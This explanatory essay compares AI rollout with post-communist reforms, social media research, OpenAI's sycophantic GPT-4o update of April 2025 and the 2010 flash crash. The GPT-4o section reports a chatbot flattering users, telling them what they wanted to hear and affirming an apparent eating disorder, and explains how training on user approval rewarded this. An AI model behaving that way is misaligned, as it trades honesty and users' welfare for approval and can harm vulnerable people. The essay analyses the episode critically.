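Economists correctly forecast some kinds of effects. They expected a recession and a jump in prices, since in ordinary theory prices rise when a government frees them during a shortage. They did not expect racketeers to take over the enforcement of contracts, or governments to lose the power to collect taxes, and hardly anyone seems to have considered a rise in deaths. They were right that output would fall and then grow, but wrong about the timing by about a year in Poland and at least five years in Russia. Detailed forecasts failed almost everywhere, except those for inflation in Hungary.

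Critics did somewhat better. Kolodko recalls that opponents of the Polish plan warned of a 25% drop in industrial production and mass unemployment, and that the government's advisers ridiculed them. He took part in these events and wrote about them afterwards, so his account may leave out warnings that proved wrong. Still, Yasin's remark about Poland suggests that comparing a country with one slightly further into the transition could be more useful than relying on a general theory.

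### The comparison with AI agents

Few writers on AI discuss this case. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) borrows the term "shock therapy" for a simulation in which cheap AI enters a market and most human sellers leave before they can learn new skills, but it does not examine the 1990s. The Asterisk essay makes the most direct comparison, which is about attitudes. More than 85% of Chinese respondents in one survey saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. The essay argues that people who lived through the layoffs learned to treat every new trend as their last chance to escape, so what looks like enthusiasm may be fear of being left behind.

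Parts of an economy may also adjust to AI at different speeds. Bruno noted that financial markets adjust to new prices almost at once, while production often takes three or four years. AI agents could widen this gap, because an agent can place an order in seconds, while a court may need years to decide who is liable for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers it plausible that faster progress in AI would raise adjustment costs. But governments in 1990 abolished the old system, whereas AI agents are arriving in economies whose shops, suppliers and courts still work. A collapse in output like Russia's is therefore unlikely unless firms dismantle what they have before the replacement is reliable. To avoid this, firms could copy China's two-track approach. A hospital, for instance, could keep its staffed booking line at its present capacity and give AI agents only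 the additional bookings.

Rules also lag behind the new participants, much as they did in Russia. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), by the economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, points out that people designed contract and company law for humans, and AI agents have no equivalent of a birth certificate or a company register. One remedy would be to register each agent to a person who is responsible for everything it does. However, courts seldom hold people liable for acts they could not have foreseen, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" cannot foresee much of what it will do. Another remedy would be to let agents own assets that a court could seize. Russia's experience suggests that such a law would be harder to enforce than to pass. A register of agents would be useful only if a cheated customer could use it to find someone and make them pay.

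The rise of the oligarchs is a warning about early winners. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that rapid technological change temporarily gives political elites more power, which they use to capture institutions. A company that controlled how most agents identify themselves or make payments might similarly oppose rules that let customers switch to a rival. So far this is only a possibility. The oligarchs also received mines and oilfields that nobody could duplicate, while a lead in AI models can disappear within months.

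The biggest difference is that the reformers of 1989 could see what they were trying to build. They could visit West Germany, read its laws and hire its officials, and many still failed. Nobody has seen a mature economy of AI agents, and *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) treats its rules as something people have yet to design. Detailed forecasts of such an economy deserve even less trust than the IMF's figure for Poland. Designers do have one advantage over the reformers. Hadfield and Koh note that researchers can test AI agents in economic games cheaply and in large numbers, whereas nobody could test the privatisation of Russia before carrying it out. But these games leave out problems such as racketeers and weak courts unless researchers think to include them, and most economists in 1990 would not have included them.

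## Social media and the studies that came after it

Social media reached most of the world within a few years, so researchers had to look for comparisons within countries, usually long after the platforms had arrived, whereas economists who studied the end of central planning could compare some 25 countries. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006. By 2021, 4.3 billion people had a social media account, and the average user spent about two and a half hours a day on the platforms, according to figures quoted in *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022). Social media is the closest precedent for chatbots because billions of people were using it before anyone had measured its effects well.

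Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, told investors in 2012 that easier sharing would make governments more accountable. The psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues had given a warning in 1998, before Facebook existed. They followed 169 people in Pittsburgh through their first year or two online and found that those who used the internet more became slightly lonelier and more depressed. When the team followed up a few years later, most of the harm had disappeared.

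Both forecasts were reasonable about the kinds of effects social media would have. Studies cited by Braghieri and colleagues found that social networks increased participation in protests, as an optimist might have hoped, but also increased hate crimes. It has been much harder to establish whether social networks help or harm people's mental health overall.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

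Facebook admitted American colleges one after another, partly because it had few servers and partly because it wanted to seem exclusive. Students could join only with an email address from an admitted college. The staggered rollout created a natural experiment, which Braghieri and colleagues studied using more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008. For 675 of their 775 colleges, they reconstructed the date each one gained access from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which then listed the newest colleges.

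Their method compares changes in students' mental health across colleges, rather than levels. Suppose the share of students with depression rises from 25% to 28% at a college that gets Facebook, and from 24% to 25% over the same period at one that doesn't have it yet. The estimated effect is (28 − 25) − (25 − 24) = 2 percentage points. The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the colleges and any trend they share. The estimate is wrong if mental health at the first college was already worsening faster. This was a concern because Facebook went first to more selective colleges, where students had worse mental health to begin with. The economists tested for this in several ways and stood by their result.

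"Social Media and Mental Health" found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from one another). That is about a fifth of the effect of losing a job, and corresponds to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. The likely reason is that students compared themselves unfavourably with others. The harm was greater among those who lived off campus and could see what they were missing, and students came to believe that their peers drank more.

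### Paying people to leave

Other researchers have paid people to give up social media. In the best-known early experiment, published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. A much larger experiment followed before the 2020 presidential election, as part of a partnership between Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and outside academics (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*). A randomly chosen 27% of participants could earn $150 by staying away for six weeks, and the rest could earn $25 by staying away for only the first week, so the experiment measured the effect of five extra weeks away.

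The table puts the results beside those from the colleges.

| What changed | Evidence | Effect on mental health or mood (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook arrived at a college, 2004–06 | Over 430,000 survey responses | 0.085 worse |
| Individuals left Facebook for four weeks, 2018 | 1,661 people | 0.09 better |
| Individuals left Facebook for five extra weeks, 2020 | 19,857 people | 0.060 better |
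| Individuals left Instagram for five extra weeks, 2020 | 15,585 people | 0.041 better |

The Instagram result is the least certain because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. For comparison, the average psychological treatment improves mood by 0.27 standard deviations. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other smartphone apps.

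The studies in the table measured different things, so their similar numbers are less reassuring than they look. When one student leaves Instagram, she misses the party invitations her friends still post there. If everyone at her college left, her friends would send the invitations some other way. An experiment on individuals therefore also captures the effect of being left out, and could show little benefit from leaving even if the whole college would be happier without the platform. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found evidence of this problem among American students. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to give it up.

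In the 2020 experiment, leaving Facebook mainly benefited people over 35, and leaving Instagram mainly benefited women under 25, although the researchers had not planned these comparisons. All the participants were adults, so the experiment offers no direct evidence about thirteen-year-olds.

The results also depended on when a study was run. In 2018, leaving Facebook made people's political views less polarised, but *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason, 2024) found an effect close to zero. Facebook had also changed. Students in 2004 and 2005 had no news feed, the stream of posts that later became the main part of the product.

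### Changing the feed

The same partnership tested the algorithms that choose and order posts. Andrew Guess and colleagues studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users for three months around the 2020 election, and gave a random group a feed with the newest posts first. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from a research institute at George Washington University, reports that this group spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* reports that attitudes also did not change when researchers removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources.

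These results show that three months of a different feed had little effect on adults who had already used Facebook for years, but they don't measure the effect of those years. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its standard algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation, so the comparison group saw an unusual feed for part of the experiment.

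A more specific change did have an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension, without needing the company's cooperation, to reorder posts on X (formerly Twitter) so that people saw more or less hostility towards the other party. Within ten days, this moved participants' feelings about that party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

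### The dispute over teenagers

The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, and younger teenagers' mental health also got worse. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause, particularly for girls. Much of his case rests on timing, since the decline began in several countries around the time teenagers moved their social lives onto phones.

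Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book in Nature and disagreed. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found either no effects or small, mixed ones. Most of the evidence is correlational, and depression may lead teenagers to use social media. American teenagers had also grown up with the 2008 financial crisis, school shootings and the opioid epidemic. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also notes that reviews have found only small associations.

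Haidt and his supporters reply that such averages mix social media with television and games, and girls with boys. Some studies of narrower groups do find a stronger link. *Young teens risk mental health harm after one year of social media* (Cunningham, 2026) reports on a study of almost 1,200 Melbourne children. Among girls aged 12 to 13 who used social media for two or more hours a day, researchers found about 11 additional cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 girls. But the researchers did not control how much the girls used social media, and those girls may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media* (Lim, Cheng and Lim, 2026) argues that the time spent matters less than how vulnerable a teenager is and what she sees.

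More correlational studies are unlikely to settle this. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. This weakens both the small correlations Odgers relies on and the larger ones Haidt's side prefers. Correlations within a school also miss any harm that users and non-users share, such as spending less time with friends in person because social life has moved online.

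The college study avoids both problems and partly supports each side. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that, under fairly strong assumptions, Facebook's arrival could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. That would be a serious harm, but other causes would account for about three quarters of the rise. The study covers students in 2005, most of whom used Facebook on a computer.

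### Australia's age limit

On December 10, 2025, Australia began requiring ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. A company that failed to do so could be fined up to A$49.5 million. Unlike the arrival of social media, this change came with a plan to study its effects. The online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 4,121 children and their parents before the law took effect and will follow them for two years, with advice from academics at Stanford and elsewhere.

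The number of accounts removed is a poor measure of how many children stopped using social media. eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) announced the companies' early figures in January. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports on 803 children aged 10 to 15, surveyed before the law and again about three months after it. The share with an account they had used in the past four weeks fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, which represents roughly 200,000 of the about 2 million Australians of that age. The share who had used any of the platforms, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. The count of removed accounts and the survey can both be right, since a child may have had several accounts, forgotten some of them and opened new ones.

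The main reason was weak enforcement. Half of the children who still had accounts said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Sleep, self-esteem and well-being had not changed. Children did more homework, but the regulator warns that the first survey ran into the summer holidays.

In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) used teenagers just over 16 as a comparison group for those just under 16, since the two groups should be alike in most other ways. They looked for a sudden jump in use at the age limit and, with 408 participants, found no clear evidence of one. However, they had designed the study to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. Subtracting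 one change from the other, as was done for the colleges, gives a relative fall of 18 points, but the groups were small, and use may rise at 16 for other reasons.

It is too early to say whether the law improves mental health, because most children are still on the platforms. But the share of children who thought that most people their age used social media has fallen from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. No experiment on individuals could produce this change, which could make leaving easier if enforcement improves. The government moved in June 2026 to double the maximum fine, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026).

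### The emotional contagion study and the A/B illusion

Australia could have learned more by introducing the limit in one state a year before the others. Governments and companies rarely do this, partly because people dislike being part of a test. Facebook learned this in June 2014, when its employee Adam Kramer and two academics published a study of whether emotions spread through the news feed.

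For one week in January 2012, researchers altered the Facebook feeds of a random selection from 689,003 users. Some saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative ones. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, and slightly more negative words. Those who saw fewer negative posts showed the opposite pattern. The effects were at most about 0.02 standard deviations, and the study measured what people wrote, which may not match how they felt.

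The study caused an outcry. None of the users knew about it, and Facebook treated their general agreement to its data policy as consent. The journal, the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, published an expression of concern that participants might not have given informed consent or had a chance to opt out. Van de Poel's list includes informing people about an experiment and letting them withdraw from it. Facebook did neither for this study, but it also did neither each time it changed its algorithm for everyone.

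Companies often run A/B tests, which give version A of a product to one random group of users and version B to another. In a 2015 article, *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, the bioethicist and lawyer Michelle Meyer described the "A/B illusion", the tendency to see such a test as a risky experiment on people while accepting either version without complaint when a company imposes it on everyone. In Facebook's case, nobody knew which feed was better for users. Happy posts might cheer people up, or might make them feel that their own lives were dull. Facebook's algorithm was already choosing among such posts, and without a test the company would have kept using it without knowing how those choices affected users.

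In 2019 Meyer and colleagues tested the idea in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one example, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety rules when they insert catheters. The director could print the rules on every doctor's badge or hang them on posters in every room. People generally thought either plan was appropriate. They were much less happy with a director who assigned patients at random to one or the other for a year and then adopted whichever saved more lives. This tendency was just as strong among people who knew more about science.

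Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn dispute that people dislike experiments as such. In 2020 they found that people rated company experiments no worse than they rated the worst treatment in them. On this view, users objected to Facebook hiding their friends' good news, and would have objected even if it had done so to everyone. Users could also reasonably object to the secrecy itself. The illusion doesn't excuse Facebook's failure to tell people, but it explains why a company may find it safer to change a product for a billion users than to test the change on a few thousand.

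### What AI developers can take from this

AI developers have the same incentive, and the social media studies suggest that their silence would make later research harder. Braghieri and colleagues could study Facebook's arrival only because an internet archive happened to have saved its front page. AI companies could publish who received which model and when. They could also easily make their releases more informative. If OpenAI had given its $20 subscribers access to Dots in random order over two months, researchers could have compared the first to get it with the last. Instead, subscribers on higher-priced plans got access first, and they probably differ from the others in income and occupation.

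Outsiders also need data on terms that a company cannot withdraw. In the 2020 partnership, Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. But Michael Wagner, who observed the project as an independent rapporteur, called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta decided whether the project would happen. Access to chatbot data is harder to arrange because conversations are more private than most posts, but a company could still let users donate theirs to researchers.

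AI is easier to study than social media in one respect, because a developer can store an old model and run it again years later to separate changes in the model from changes in the people using it. Nobody can bring back the Facebook of 2005, because it consisted largely of what its users posted.

A chatbot answers one person at a time, so someone who gives it up does not lose touch with friends who keep using it. Experiments on individuals, which researchers have begun to run for chatbots, should therefore be more informative than the studies that paid people to deactivate Facebook. They would still not measure effects that depend on other people's use. A pupil who stops using a chatbot remains in a class where the teacher has changed the homework because of chatbots. Researchers would have to assign whole schools to use chatbots or go without them to measure that effect.

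Studies of AI agents have an even greater need to compare whole communities, because agents affect people who never chose to use them. Suppose 200 people in a town want a restaurant table on Saturday and there are 100 tables. Half of the people have agents that book a table the moment it becomes free, and they get 70 of the tables. A study comparing individuals would show that an agent raises the chance of getting a table from 30% to 70%. But the town has no more tables than before, and if everyone had an equally fast agent, each person's chance would return to 50%. Researchers would see this only by comparing towns with agents to towns without them.

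## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to ChatGPT on a small number of users, who liked it. The company then released the update to everyone but withdrew it within days, because the chatbot had begun to flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI published two accounts of the mistake, so outsiders can learn how it tested the update, why the tests missed the problem and how the company discovered it.

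The update changed GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Complaints soon followed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

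AI researchers had anticipated this behaviour, which they call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic showed that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so training on their preferences can make a model more sycophantic. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o. Researchers had therefore correctly predicted the kind and direction of the problem, but nobody had forecast that this particular update would cause trouble.

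### How training on approval produced flattery

After pretraining, OpenAI trains a model on examples of good answers. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

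These votes are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also like answers that agree with them. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about a weak business plan, and OpenAI gives two possible answers scores out of 10 for quality and for users' approval.

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
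| Honest | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

In this example, training favours flattery once approval counts for more than a third of the total, so a modest change in the weights can reverse the result. OpenAI's early assessment was that something similar had happened. The update combined several changes, including the new signal and better use of memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

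### Why the tests missed it

The update did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, but none of the company's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test that compared models by users' votes, their preferences between answers and how they used the product.

The A/B test came closest to real use, but it measured users' approval, which is nearly the same thing that the update had trained the model to win. A model trained this way will do well on such a test, whatever else it does. This was what nuclear safety engineers call a common-cause failure, because users' liking for agreement distorted both the training and the test. Michelle Meyer's defence of A/B tests still holds, but such a test protects users only if the company measures something that matters to their welfare.

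The test was also a poor guide to later effects. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If ChatGPT encourages a user to quit their job, the user might press thumbs-up that evening and regret quitting a month later.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers instead of their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update properly, because it had expected the effects to be subtle. Users therefore had little reason to suspect the advice they were getting had changed.

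### Small percentages of 800 million people

OpenAI said that it had learned from the episode how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In October 2025 it published estimates of how many seemed to be in serious trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share of weekly users whose conversations explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent at 0.15%, and the share showing possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). The numbers of people were therefore about

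800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million, and

800 million × 0.0007 = 560,000.

Adding the two numbers could count some people twice, since the groups may overlap. Of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September 2026, the same percentages would be 1.8 million and 840,000 people, even if neither ChatGPT nor its users' health had changed.

Such estimates are also very sensitive to detection errors. Suppose 500 in a million users are planning suicide, and the software finds 450 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will flag about 1,450 people, or 0.145%, although the true share is 0.05%. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. The software will also miss people who hide their intentions.

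Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT was doing harm. If 1.1 million of these users would have been planning suicide that week without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT raised the total by 100,000. If 1.3 million would have been, it lowered the total by 100,000. OpenAI would record 1.2 million in both cases. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs a comparison group that doesn't use ChatGPT or uses a different version of it.

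OpenAI had clinicians compare answers from GPT-4o and its newer GPT-5 in difficult conversations. They judged that GPT-5 gave 39 to 52% fewer undesirable answers, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. This is good evidence that the answers improved, but the comparison didn't measure what happened to users.

### Trials and a natural experiment

A month before the faulty update, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a randomised trial of how ChatGPT affects people, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

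The differences between the groups were small. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Those who spoke to the chatbot were a little less lonely than those who typed, though this advantage shrank with heavy use. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Because every group used ChatGPT, the researchers could not tell whether it had caused these overall changes or whether something else had, such as the season.

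The trial's most worrying result provides the weakest evidence of causation. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial. But the researchers set only a minimum time for talking to it, so people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk for longer.

Averages can also hide harm to a few people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of more than 3 million conversations, found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. At OpenAI's October rate of 0.15%, a trial of 981 people would include one or two with signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Researchers would need about 16,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that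 rate. That is slightly fewer people in total than took part in the Facebook and Instagram experiment of 2020, so a large company could run such a trial.

Italy provided a natural experiment on a larger scale. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from GitHub, a code-sharing site, to compare programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. In their first study, of more than 8,000 programmers, Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time. In a later study of more than 36,000 users, they found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced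 ones became less productive at routine tasks.

The two results are hard to reconcile, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either. The ban was short and easy to evade, and it came only four months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people could have built their working habits around it. The evidence from the ban is also about coding, not loneliness or delusions.

Later trials tested companionship more directly, with more useful comparison groups. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews several. Talking to an AI companion, a chatbot designed for friendship or emotional support, relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly chosen person worked better than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. College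 students who received a wellness chatbot for six weeks reported better well-being than those who did not. But Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano found no significant overall effect on people's social lives when they compared three weeks of a companion chatbot with three weeks of word games.

These trials suggest that a chatbot can comfort people in the short term, but it is much less clear whether it benefits them over a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. Both findings could be right if a chatbot comforts people at first but gradually takes the place of their friends.

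The experiments most relevant to the April update compared a sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two such experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own. People who got the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. These higher ratings and the willingness to return would have counted in the update's favour in OpenAI's A/B test, which would not have measured the change in people's attitudes to their quarrels.

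### The lawsuits and the end of GPT-4o

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, their complaint alleged that ChatGPT had become his confidant and that OpenAI had the means to stop dangerous conversations but did not use them. Adam died on April 11, two weeks before the faulty update, so the suit is about GPT-4o's ordinary behaviour, which restoring the previous version could not have fixed.

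Other families also sued, and early in 2026 a California court combined many of the cases. By July, OpenAI faced about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Eight American states sued on October 14. They treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to keep them engaged, whereas OpenAI describes the April episode as a mistake (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The families' cases were still in court on December 1 (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

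The courts may force OpenAI to disclose internal records, which could settle what its staff knew. They are less likely to establish how often ChatGPT does harm. Families may sue after a death, but people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a helpline have no reason to, so the cases can't show how many people were harmed compared with how many were helped. A court can still find that OpenAI was negligent towards a particular person without knowing ChatGPT's overall effect.

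Withdrawing GPT-4o itself took much longer than withdrawing the update. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but some paying users objected that they preferred its warmth, and the company brought it back. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that the model would leave ChatGPT on February 13, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. This is Collingridge's control dilemma on a small scale. OpenAI could reverse a four-day-old update overnight, but after more than a year some users had grown attached to the model, and their attachment was one of its critics' concerns.

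### The argument for iterative deployment

In March 2025, a few weeks before the update, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defended the company's policy of iterative deployment, or releasing systems early to learn from real use. The argument depends on whether AI progress is continuous. If it is, the current system is the best source of lessons about the next one. If artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all the cognitive tasks a person can, instead arrived in one sudden jump, experience with weaker systems would help little, and developers should treat each of them with great caution. The document adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt.

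OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, for fear of misuse, and later presented that decision as an example of the older, more cautious thinking. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had been closely involved in the decision and disputed this account. He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which was already iterative deployment, and that nobody had based the decision on a belief in sudden jumps. He was more worried about the burden of proof. If people come to see the caution over GPT-2 as a mistake, he argued, "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone will delay a release (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

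The April update confirms Brundage's worry on a small scale. The testers suspected a problem but had no numbers to support it, and OpenAI released the model. Robert Trager, an AI governance expert at Oxford, raised a different objection, that iterative deployment works best when each release differs only slightly from the last. OpenAI thought the April update was such a release, but concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a small launch. Even Trager's condition is therefore hard to apply in advance.

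Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said that no other industry could do it. In medicine, by comparison, a company usually tests a new drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, and then hundreds or thousands assigned at random to the drug or an alternative. It must also decide beforehand what counts as success. Showing that patients liked the drug is rarely enough, because they may also like a harmful one, such as an addictive painkiller.

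The comparison has limits. A drug stays the same for decades, but OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, so a trial lasting several years would end after the model it tested had been replaced. Drug trials also miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a given side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, which is far too high for a product with 500 million users. OpenAI could still adopt the most useful part of the method by choosing a measure of users' welfare in advance and comparing random groups of users for a month or two.

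### Did OpenAI need to release the update to learn this?

The best argument for iterative deployment is that real use revealed the problem within three days, after OpenAI's own tests had missed it. The company could then reverse the change and add a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) likewise reports that limited internal use of a later model revealed failures that earlier tests had not caught.

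But OpenAI did not need hundreds of millions of people to discover sycophancy. Researchers had already described it, and test questions that included wrong opinions for the model to agree with could probably have detected it before launch. If wider use was necessary, 1% of users would still have been 5 million people. A group that size would probably have complained just as quickly, provided OpenAI had told them about the change and read their feedback. The smaller A/B test raised no such alarm, partly because OpenAI was looking at aggregate results.

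The problem was also easy to detect, because the flattery was obvious to anyone who read the answers. A model that made people slightly more isolated over a year would produce no striking screenshots, and its users might rate it highly. To detect that effect, OpenAI would have to keep a random group of users on an older model for months and ask both them and users of the new model about their lives. Nothing in its published account of the April update suggests that it did this, so nobody can say how many people, if any, the update harmed in those few days.

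## Automated trading and pricing

The April update affected ChatGPT's users one at a time. When many programs interact, trouble can arise even if each works as its maker intended. Financial markets were the first place where large numbers of programs interacted faster than people could follow. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered most of the loss in about 15 minutes, with no news to explain either movement.

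### May 6, 2010, minute by minute

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One E-mini was worth about $55,000 that afternoon, and E-minis traded only on CME Group's electronic exchange in Chicago. Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), spent almost five months reconstructing events and released their *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* on September 30.

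At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The order was large but ordinary, and the company had made similar trades for decades, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

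This rule works well if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding large positions. Suppose the market trades 20,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If the high-frequency traders then pass contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, even though no new investor wants to buy.

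| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | Waddell & Reed's program begins to sell |
| 2:41 | Prices start to fall steeply across the market |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 E-minis but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders have shrunk to under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
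| 2:49 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, trade at one cent, down from $39.98 three minutes earlier |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

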